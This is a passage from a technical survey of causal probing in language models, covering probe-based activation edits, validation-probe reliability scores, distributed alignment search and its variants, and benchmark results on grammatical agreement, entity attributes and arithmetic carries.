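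Researchers edited activations this way before they borrowed the named attacks. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes for grammatical number on a recurrent language model, which updates an internal state word by word. While the model was partway through a difficult sentence, they used the gradient of the probe's error to nudge that state towards the correct number. The model then chose the right verb form much more often.

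In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested several models based on BERT, a 2018 transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They used sentences with two possible grammatical structures, and probes that predicted how far apart words are in the syntax tree. They edited the models' activations until the probe's predictions fitted one structure or the other. In some models, the output shifted to fit the chosen structure. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this method is similar to theirs.

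In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The model never received a picture of the board, but nonlinear probes could predict the state of each square from the model's activations. They edited the activations until the probe's prediction for one square changed, and repeated the edit in the following layers. The model's predicted moves then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even for boards that cannot arise in a real game. This is stronger evidence than a flipped verb, because an imprecise edit could reverse a choice between two verbs by accident but would be unlikely to produce the legal moves for one particular board.

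### Removing a direction or crossing the boundary

Linear methods don't need to follow a gradient, because the probe's weights already give the direction. If $w$ has unit length, then

$$\tilde h = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

removes everything the activation held along it. This is the subspace edit with a target value of zero. One removal is seldom enough, because a new probe can often still predict the concept from what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a second probe on the projected activations, removes its direction as well, and repeats. RLACE looks for the whole subspace at once. It sets up a contest between a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions and a linear classifier that tries to predict the concept from what is left.

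Removing a concept can show that the output depends on it, but doesn't clearly predict the new output, because neither "is" nor "are" is correct for a subject without a number. Later layers can also restore the concept. Davies and colleagues report that this often happened when earlier researchers used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's early layers, probably because BERT also encodes these properties nonlinearly. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way than INLP.

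AlterRep starts from the directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that INLP finds, but puts the activation on a chosen side of each probe's boundary instead of on the boundary itself. If each $w_i$ has unit length and points towards plural, the edit that makes a sentence plural is

$$\tilde h = P h + \alpha \sum_i |w_i^\top h|\, w_i,$$

where $P$ is INLP's combined projection and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

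A probe might separate singular from plural sentences along a single direction, with the boundary at 0 and a singular sentence at $-2$. Removal sets that sentence's coordinate to 0. AlterRep moves it to 2 if $\alpha = 1$, which mirrors it across the boundary, and to 0.2 if $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 1$, a plural sentence that starts at 2 stays there. A gradient edit using the same probe would push both sentences further towards plural, by an amount that depends mainly on the limit on the edit's size.

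### Scoring an edit with a second set of probes

Testing whether an edit worked requires more than the probe that computed it, because the edit was made to change that probe's prediction. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) uses validation probes, which are trained on separate sentences and not used in the intervention. One validation probe predicts the property that the edit should change, here the subject's grammatical number. Another predicts a property that should stay the same, here the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb, such as "senators".

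Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property. Let $p_v(\cdot \mid \tilde h)$ be the validation probe's probabilities for that property after the edit, and let $d$ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the edit is meant to set the property to $z'$, the ideal prediction $e_{z'}$ gives all the probability to $z'$, and

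$$C = 1 - d\big(p_v(\cdot \mid \tilde h),\, e_{z'}\big) = p_v(z' \mid \tilde h).$$

The completeness of such an edit is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the target value. For removal, the ideal is an even split over the $k$ possible values, and the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d\big(p_v(\cdot \mid \tilde h),\, \text{uniform}\big).$$

An even split makes sense here, although 70% of the subjects in the test data are singular. The network is frozen and cannot adapt to the edit, and Canby and colleagues want the same to be true of the validation probe. A probe trained on edited activations would adapt by learning to predict the more common value.

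Selectivity measures how little the other property changed. If $p_e$ and $\tilde p_e$ are the second validation probe's probabilities before and after the edit, then

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tilde p_e,\, p_e)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min p_e,\ \max p_e\big),$$

where $m$ is the largest shift possible from the starting point. Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.95 for "senators" before the edit and 0.5 after it. The shift is 0.45 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is 0.53. This measure has nothing to do with the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

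Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Reliability is high only if completeness and selectivity are both high. An edit that leaves the activation unchanged is perfectly selective, but its completeness is near zero, so its reliability is too.

### Which edits score best

Canby and colleagues first applied these measures to BERT. They took sentences from Wikipedia, hid the verb in each, and edited the activation at its position. Without an edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of cases. They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes used for editing, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the rest for testing. The last-layer scores follow, with each method at the edit strength that gave it the highest reliability.

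| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | across the boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The removal methods disturbed the other noun's number least but left much of the subject's number in place. After INLP removed eight dimensions, its completeness was 0.33, which means the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on average. AlterRep achieved perfect completeness with $\alpha = 0.1$, so moving the coordinates across the boundary was enough even when they were a tenth of their original size.

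In BERT, AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. Gradient edits did best in layers 1 to 9, and in every layer of the four other models that Canby and colleagues tested. Those models, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, predict the next word, as current language models do. In their last layers, gradient edits had a reliability of 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 for AlterRep and 0.11 to 0.84 for INLP. INLP also beat AlterRep on all three Pythia models, so the ranking of methods on BERT is a poor guide to their ranking on other models.

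Canby and colleagues suggest that middle layers may encode number nonlinearly, and that the last layer has to make it linear so that the network can read off the answer. They acknowledge that GPT-2 doesn't fit this account, since INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in its last layer. Their gradient edits also used nonlinear probes while the linear methods used linear ones, so the advantage could come from the probe or from the way of moving the activation. Applying a gradient edit to a linear probe would help separate these explanations, and Davies and colleagues had already proposed comparing gradient edits on linear and nonlinear probes. The form of the validation probe seems to matter less. With linear validation probes, the methods ranked in much the same order, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank.

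Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, later used the same scores and the same source of sentences but got different results. When they edited the last layer of Llama-3-8B, AlterRep was far more reliable (0.77) than PGD (0.47) or FGSM (0.42). On Pythia-70M, the two gradient edits scored 0.61 and AlterRep scored 0.49. Those gradient scores are far below the 0.92 and higher that Canby and colleagues obtained on similar models. The models differ, and Khorasani and colleagues used these methods as baselines for their own, but such a wide gap suggests that the details of the probe and the choice of $\epsilon$ matter a great deal.

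Khorasani and colleagues' own method moves the activation along the gradient of the difference between the two verbs' output scores, without using a probe to compute the edit. Its reliability on these sentences was 0.87 for Llama-3-8B and 0.89 for Pythia-70M. They argue that a probe imposes its own boundary on the activations, and that this boundary may not match how the network uses the property.

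All the methods in the first study became more complete but less selective as their strength increased. Gradient edits on GPT-2 and Pythia gained a lot of completeness for a small loss of selectivity. More complete edits also had a larger effect on the verb, and at their most effective strengths the gradient edits and AlterRep almost always changed BERT's choice. On Pythia-160M, however, the gradient edits affected the verb most at a strength well above the most reliable one, where they did much more damage to the other noun's number. Choosing the strength by its effect on the output would have made the edit too strong there.

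### Damage to correlated concepts

Before these experiments, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that using a probe to remove one concept is likely to damage others. They argued that a trained probe will probably also use features of any other concept that tends to occur with the target concept, even if the activation contains everything needed to predict the target perfectly. Removing the probe's direction then removes part of the other concept and may leave part of the target behind.

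A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, $a$, is the subject's number ($+1$ for plural, $-1$ for singular) plus random noise with variance 1. The second, $b$, is the nearby noun's number, coded the same way but without noise. Plural and singular are equally common, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.5. Because $a$ is noisy, $b$ helps predict the subject's number, and the least-squares probe weights $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 3 to 2.

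Projecting out this direction leaves a single quantity, $2a - 3b$. Its correlation with the subject's number is 0.15, compared with 0.76 for the probe's prediction, so a little information about the subject's number remains. Its absolute correlation with the nearby noun's number is 0.60, whereas $b$ alone matched that number perfectly. A second round of INLP would remove the only remaining direction, and with it all the activation's information about either noun.

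Edits have the same problem as removal. An edit along the same probe's weights changes $b$ by two units for every three units of change in $a$. If the verb then changes, this could be because the network uses the nearby noun.

Canby and colleagues reply that the earlier experiments tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a concept after its removal, whereas causal probing examines what a frozen model already uses. They add that those experiments covered only linear removal, not nonlinear edits or edits that set a concept to a new value. Their own study covers the missing cases. They deliberately kept the natural correlation between the two nouns in the data for the probes used to make the edits, but removed it from the data for the validation probes. In the test sentences, the nearby noun is plural about 29% of the time after a plural subject and about 14% after a singular one.

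The results support the reply for some networks and the criticism for others. On GPT-2 and Pythia, gradient edits changed the subject's number with little effect on the other noun's. On BERT, FGSM's selectivity of 0.40 means it shifted the prediction for the other noun by 60% of the largest possible amount on average. If a probe has picked up a correlated feature, edits made with it will change that feature whether or not anyone retrains the network afterwards, so the distinction between frozen and fine-tuned models does not remove the problem. The study also tracks one non-target property, which is defined for only about 17% of the sentences, so a high selectivity score does not rule out changes to tense, topic or anything else in the activation.

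### Why a validation probe cannot show causal use

A validation probe is trained on different sentences from the probe used to make the edit, so it can catch an edit that exploits a quirk of the first probe. But it takes the same activation as input and has no more access to the later layers than the first probe does, so both can make the same mistake.

Suppose an activation encodes the subject's grammatical number in both a noisy coordinate $u$, which later layers use to choose the verb, and a clean coordinate $n$, which they don't use. A probe trained to predict number will rely almost entirely on $n$ because it is the better predictor, and so will a validation probe trained on other sentences. A gradient edit changes $n$ from singular to plural but barely changes $u$, so completeness and selectivity are both close to 1 even though the verb stays singular. An edit that flipped only $u$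 would change the verb but have a completeness score close to 0.

More data would not solve this, because $n$ predicts number in every natural sentence. On Mess3, edits along the unpenalised probe's directions did almost nothing, but they would probably have looked complete if measured with a second probe trained the same way.

Canby and colleagues treat a reliable edit as a precondition for drawing conclusions about the network, and they don't claim to have shown that BERT uses the subject's number. They measure the effect on the verb separately, and only for edits in the last layer, where the activation at the masked verb's position has already passed through the whole stack. BERT almost always chooses the right verb, so a probe there could predict the subject's number from that choice. A result from the probe-free method of Khorasani and colleagues supports this possibility. In the last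 layer, the method's gradient is the difference between the two verbs' output vectors, and moving Llama-3-8B's activations along it gave a completeness of 0.94 for the subject's number. The direction that selects the verb therefore also changes the number probe's output. An edit in a middle layer would be a harder test, because the later layers would still have to use the edited number to choose a verb.

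## Learning an intervention from its effect on the output

A coordinate can predict a concept even if later layers don't use it. To test whether they do, an experimenter can swap the coordinate's value between sentences and check whether the model's choice of verb changes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains on this kind of test. It starts with a random subspace, swaps the subspace's contents between pairs of inputs, and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until the swaps have the intended effect on the output.

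### How distributed alignment search works

The effect an intervention should have on the output depends on a hypothesis about how the network solves its task. Geiger and colleagues state this hypothesis as a high-level causal model, a short algorithm with named intermediate variables. For subject-verb agreement, the only variable is the subject's number, and swapping it should always make the network output the source sentence's verb. A task with two variables shows more clearly why DAS needs the algorithm.

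In their first experiment, they trained a small network on sequences of four objects $(w, x, y, z)$. The correct answer is True if $w = x$ and $y = z$ both hold or both fail, and False otherwise. The hypothesis is that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

If the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input is (C, D, E, F), the answer is True for both, because both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source. Replacing the base's result for the first pair with the source's makes the algorithm output False, because the first pair now counts as unequal while the second still counts as equal. If the network works the same way, part of its activation holds the result for the first pair, and replacing that part with the source's should make the network output False too. Copying the whole activation from the source would instead give True, the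 source's own answer.

The experimenter chooses the algorithm, the variable to swap, the intervention site and the number of dimensions $r$. DAS then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a base and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base with the chosen variable set to its value on the source. The result is the counterfactual label $y^*$.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the site.
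3. Rotate both activations with a matrix $Q$, replace the first $r$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activation and compare the output with $y^*$.
5. Use the gradient of the error to update $Q$. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.

The matrix $Q$ is orthogonal: its $d$ rows are perpendicular and have unit length, so it changes the axes without stretching anything, and its transpose undoes it. Let $m$ be a vector with ones in its first $r$ entries and zeros in the rest. The edited activation is

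$$\tilde h_Q = Q^\top\big[(1-m)\circ Qh_b + m\circ Qh_s\big],$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. This is the same interchange as before, with the first $r$ rows of $Q$ as the matrix $R$. The loss over $N$ pairs is

$$L_{\text{out}}(Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y^*_i \mid x_{b,i},\; h_{b,i} \leftarrow \tilde h_{Q,i}\big).$$

After training, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

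$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_{b,i},\; h_{b,i} \leftarrow \tilde h_{Q,i}) = y^*_i\big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the network's answer after the edit, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means every swap had the predicted effect.

A two-neuron example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its activation is

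$$h = x_1\,(0.94,\ 0.34) + x_2\,(-0.34,\ 0.94),$$

and it answers True if the two entries add up to more than 1.8. With the base $(0, 1)$ and the source $(1, 1)$, swapping the first input should produce True. The activations are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ and $(0.60, 1.28)$. Swapping the first neuron gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which adds up to only 1.54, so the network answers False. Swapping the coordinate along $(0.94, 0.34)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$, which adds up to 1.88, and the network answers True. The network does follow the algorithm, but its variables lie at an angle of 20° to its neurons.

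On the equality task, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while the best result from a search over groups of individual neurons was 0.60. Geiger and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparisons at the end. This algorithm solves the task equally well, but its IIA stayed around 0.5. So DAS could not align the network with every algorithm that solves the task.

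However, they measured these accuracies on the training pairs and kept the best of three runs. A second experiment shows that even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace stores. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the relation between the two words. But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. The later layers could compute the relation from these identities, so the site need not have stored the relation itself.

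### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS leaves the choice of $r$ to the experimenter, and trying every size from one to several thousand is too expensive. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size trainable in a version they call Boundless DAS. It replaces the zeros and ones of $m$ with values in between:

$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

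Here $k$ indexes the rotated coordinates, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the start and end of the variable's block. Because $\sigma$ is smooth, gradient descent can learn these boundaries along with $Q$. The temperature $\beta$ sets how gradual they are. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and $\beta = 10$, coordinate 90 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 110 takes 27%. Wu and colleagues lower $\beta$ during training and round the mask to zeros and ones before evaluating it.

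Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that ask it to say yes only if a price lies between two amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly, so task accuracy can't show which one Alpaca uses. The algorithm with one variable, for whether the price is above the lower bound, reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90 at its best layer and position. Adding a separate variable for the upper bound gave 0.86. An algorithm that measures the distance from the middle of the range reached 0.70, and one that stores the range as a unit reached 0.72, but a random rotation already gives about 0.60 for these two.

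In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions. The learned rotations also worked on prompts outside the training set. A rotation trained on the range $5.49–$8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 on the range $2.51–$5.51. Another, trained on yes/no answers, reached 0.83 when the prompt asked for True or False. It did worse in the last few layers, where Alpaca apparently prepares the specific word to output. These tests are better evidence of a stable variable than a high score on the training prompts.

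### The same edit with a different goal

Representation finetuning (ReFT) trains the same subspace edit for control, with learned target values in place of a source run. The experimenter supplies prompts $x$ with the desired responses $y$, and training minimises

$$-\sum \log p\big(y \mid x,\; h \leftarrow h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)\big)$$

over $R$, $W$ and $b$, again with the network's own weights fixed. If $W = R$ and $b = 0$, the edit does nothing. If $W = 0$, it writes the same values $b$ into every activation, which might be enough to make a model always choose plural verbs. Other settings make the new values depend on the input. For $d = 4096$ and $r = 4$, this takes 32,772 parameters at one site, still very few next to the billions in the network.

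Unlike a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), success in learning an intervention from its effect on the output can't show that the model carries out a given algorithm, because training never compares that effect with what an algorithm predicts.

### What a probe's training leaves out

A linear probe and a one-dimensional DAS both learn a single vector, so the difference between them lies entirely in what they fit it to. A probe fits the activations, whereas DAS fits the consequences of changing them. Their gradients make this concrete. For a probe with weight vector $w$ that assigns probability $p$ to plural, the gradient from one sentence is

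$$\nabla_w L_{\text{probe}} = (p - c)\,h,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a plural sentence and 0 for a singular one. Nothing in it depends on the later layers.

For DAS, let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, so that the edited activation is $\tilde h = h_b + (v^\top\Delta)\,v$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output loss with respect to $\tilde h$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_v L_{\text{out}} = (v^\top\Delta)\,g + (g^\top v)\,\Delta,$$

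before the step that keeps $v$ at unit length. The vector $\Delta$ shows where the two activations differ, and $g$ shows how the later layers respond to a small change. If those layers ignore the site altogether, $g$ is zero and $v$ doesn't move, although a probe there could still train well.

Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters for editing. They used 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models of different sizes, with 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per task. Each method supplied one direction for the same kind of interchange. The score is the change in the log-odds of the source's next word relative to the base's. In the agreement example with a singular base, this is the increase in $z = \log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is})$. They took the largest average effect across positions in each layer, then averaged these effects over layers.

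On the largest model compared, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the probe's direction scored 3.42 and the DAS direction scored 9.95. These scores mean the odds were multiplied by about 31 and 21,000. The difference between class averages scored 2.91, close to the probe's score, and a random direction scored 0.01.

Linear discriminant analysis, another supervised method, scored only 0.27. It divides the difference between class averages by the covariance of the activations, and for two classes this gives the same direction as an unpenalised least-squares probe. It probably scored poorly because directions with tiny variance receive huge weights, a problem that Emneby and colleagues worked out for regression.

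### Control tasks for interventions

DAS might score so well because it can make a network do almost anything. Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to a language model with random weights and found subspaces that moved probability to arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give". These subspaces failed all the tests on altered prompts, unlike those found in Alpaca.

Arora and colleagues built a control by adapting the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. They kept the sentences and the two classes but replaced the expected next words with "dog" and "give". They defined a method's selectivity as its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control.

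| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had a larger effect than the probe at every model size, but the probe was more selective in models with 160 million parameters or more. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the output during training.

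However, the control disadvantages DAS more than the probe. DAS is retrained on the new words and learns to produce them. The probe isn't trained on the output, and its two classes stay the same, so its direction does not change. Low selectivity therefore shows that DAS could have produced a large effect without an existing mechanism for the task, but not that the direction learned for "is" and "are" is unrelated to how the model chooses verbs.

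### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

An intervention can have a large effect on the intended answer and also damage everything else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this using entities with several attributes. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the subspace for continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia. The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

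The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The final score, Disentangle, is the average of the two. An edit that does nothing scores about 50%, because it leaves both the target and the other attributes unchanged.

Ordinary DAS trains only for the Cause score. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which also penalises changes to the other attributes. For a target attribute $A$ and $K$ others, its loss is

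$$L = L_{\text{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{A' \neq A} L_{\text{iso}}(A').$$

Each $L_{\text{iso}}$ term is the cross-entropy between the edited model's answer about $A'$ and the base entity's true value. These terms are auxiliary objectives in the sense used here, but they are computed from the model's output, without a probe. They require the experimenter to know which side effects to look for and to have labelled prompts for each.

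The table gives Disentangle scores on Llama 2 7B, with each method at its best layer. The adversarial probe finds its subspace through the same kind of adversarial training as RLACE, but the experiment swaps the subspace's contents instead of erasing them.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
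| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The probe did no better on this measure than leaving the model alone would have. DAS did better, and the additional loss terms helped most on new prompts. Whole-state patching scored worst of the five because it copies every attribute at once.

Even multi-task DAS could not separate some attributes, notably a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in the model's representations than in any one method. The Iso score of multi-task DAS for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a site that is good for changing an attribute can be too early for changing it without affecting others.

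### Later benchmarks

Both comparisons date from 2024 and used models that were then about a year old. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and a wider set of tasks. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Others involve arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. A method must supply a site and a set of features, and it succeeds if swapping a feature has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in an algorithm.

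DAS again did best at locating causal variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. People who developed DAS also worked on all three benchmarks, but MIB somewhat reduces the risk of favouring DAS because anyone can submit a method and the final evaluation uses a private test set.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. In the part on causal variables, one team entered two methods and achieved significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps from activations to features. So the linear rotation in DAS is probably not the best choice. But a nonlinear map can also fit more arbitrary relationships, so the control tasks matter more as the maps become more flexible.

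### When training on the output finds nothing

Training on the output doesn't guarantee that DAS finds a working intervention. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in multi-digit addition. The study covers three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but Dalton probed and edited the activations of only two: the one after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and the final model after further training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

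Dalton first trained linear probes to predict whether a column receives a carry from the column to its right. At the last token of the prompt, their accuracy averaged 71.1% across layers for the earlier version and 73.8% for the final one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, the probes reached only 57.2% and 60.8%. The probes could therefore read information about carries at some positions, but far from perfectly.

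Dalton moved each activation along the probe's direction to the average position of the opposite class, then compared the effect with that of equally large moves in random perpendicular directions. The difference in their effects on the model's preference for the predicted answer was 0.004 nats (units of natural log probability) for the earlier version and −0.002 for the final one, neither distinguishable from zero.

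Boundless DAS was the natural next step because a variable that a single probe direction misses could still occupy a larger subspace. Dalton chose pairs in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, in 1213 + 1324 = 2537, the units digits add up to 7, so nothing carries. A suitable source problem has units digits 8 and 9, which add up to 17, so its answer also ends in 7 but there is a carry of 1. After the swap, the model should answer 2547.

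Training used 1,024 such pairs, and another 256 helped select the layer, position and best run. On 64 held-out pairs, the earlier version gave the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) and the final model for eight (12.5%). Accuracy on the 256 tuning pairs was similarly low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the held-out problems weren't unusually hard. The learned subspaces took up about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, far more than the variables in Alpaca did. For the earlier version, the edit left all the other digits intact only 62.5% of the time.

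Whole-state patching also failed. Dalton tried all 31 boundaries between layers and spans of up to eight tokens on a small development set, then tested the chosen configuration on 64 new pairs, where it never produced the complete predicted answer. This makes it less likely that DAS chose the wrong directions at a good site, because copying the whole state across a short span didn't transfer the carry either.

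The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than any of these edits covered, or the model may represent it nonlinearly. Dalton also leaves open the possibility that the optimisation failed, or that the model doesn't use carries as the schoolbook algorithm does. Each DAS run tests an algorithm, a site and a linear subspace together, so a low IIA is evidence against the combination but doesn't show which part is wrong.

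## How output-only training can mislead

Even when a DAS intervention works, its success can be hard to interpret. On Arora and colleagues' grammatical benchmark, the DAS direction typically changes the output two to three times as much as whole-state patching. This is odd because the whole activation contains the part that DAS copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether the larger effect comes from the network or from the training objective.

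They first found that a coding error accounts for some of the published differences between methods. The benchmark's released code swaps the base and source positions when passing them to its interventions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With the order corrected, probes and differences between class averages come close to whole-state patching on those tasks, so the scores given earlier for these two methods are probably too low. DAS still scores higher than whole-state patching on all 19. On the ten unaffected tasks, all 90 published DAS scores are higher than those for whole-state patching, compared with 76 of 600 for the other methods.

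### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ again be the difference between the source and base activations. Let $g$ now be the gradient of $z$, the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's, taken halfway between the two activations. To first order, which means ignoring how the gradient changes along the way, whole-state patching changes $z$ by

$$G \approx g^\top \Delta.$$

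An interchange along a unit direction $d$ adds only $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$ to the base activation, so its effect is

$$e(d) \approx (g^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

Now take a full set of perpendicular unit directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$. The matrices $d_j d_j^\top$ add up to the identity, so

$$\sum_j e(d_j) \approx g^\top\Big(\sum_j d_j d_j^\top\Big)\Delta = g^\top\Delta \approx G.$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, whichever method is used to choose the parts. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

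Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. Going from base to source changes only the first coordinate, but the output responds equally to both coordinates.

| Edit | Change to the activation | Effect on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

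The direction in the third row lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ and has the largest effect of any single direction. The extra 0.207 comes from moving the activation 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ. The perpendicular direction in the last row undoes that movement, so its effect is negative. If the first coordinate held grammatical number, the direction $(1, 0)$ would isolate it perfectly and still have a smaller effect than the direction in the third row.

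For a single pair, the largest effect is $\tfrac12(g^\top\Delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert)$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\Delta$, and is less than 90°, the ratio of this maximum to the whole-state effect is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

which is 1.207 at 45° and grows quickly as the angle approaches 90°. With many pairs, the mean effect of $d$ is $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the average of $\tfrac12(g\Delta^\top + \Delta g^\top)$ over the pairs. The smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$ bound the effects that one direction can have, and the eigenvalues add up to the whole-state effect. All of this can be computed before any training.

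### Changing only the objective

Where a learned direction ends up within these bounds depends on its training objective, and Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish three kinds:

- An effect-seeking objective keeps improving as the effect grows. Cross-entropy on the source's answer, the usual loss for DAS, behaves this way until the probability of that answer is close to 1.
- A target-aimed objective is lowest at a chosen effect. An example is the squared difference between the effect of the edit and the effect of replacing the entire input.
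- A representation-only objective ignores the effect of the intervention. Linear probes and differences between class averages belong here.

Suppose the network gives "are" a probability of 0.8 on the plural sentence. An edit that exactly reproduces the source run then has a cross-entropy loss of 0.22, and one that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training DAS on this loss will favor the second edit, although the network never produces that probability on its own.

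They tested the theory on 90 tasks from six published sources, covering agreement and other grammar, sentiment, facts about cities, and choosing the right name in a sentence. The fourteen models had between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They began with the readout, the activation after the last layer at the final position. The output depends on the input only through this vector, so whole-state patching there has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this effect the total effect $T$. They trained one DAS direction per run, using the same three random starting points for each loss.

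Cross-entropy training gave a direction whose effect was significantly above $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model with enough data and a clear total effect. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. Training with a squared error aimed at $T$ gave directions whose effects were a median of 3.0% away from $T$. CDAS, a variant of DAS that matches the source run's whole next-word distribution, gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$. Only the loss differed, so it must account for most of the excess.

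On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation was 79.7°. By the formula above, the part of that change along a single direction can then have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole change. The maximum effect predicted from the angle was usually within a few percent of the largest effect found by direct search.

The exceptions also fit the explanation. Cross-entropy training failed to exceed $T$ in 28 cases where some direction could have, and 27 of these were tasks where the base sentence's answer was always "ever". The models already gave "ever" a probability of about 0.005, so lowering it further would have raised the log-odds considerably but barely reduced the cross-entropy loss.

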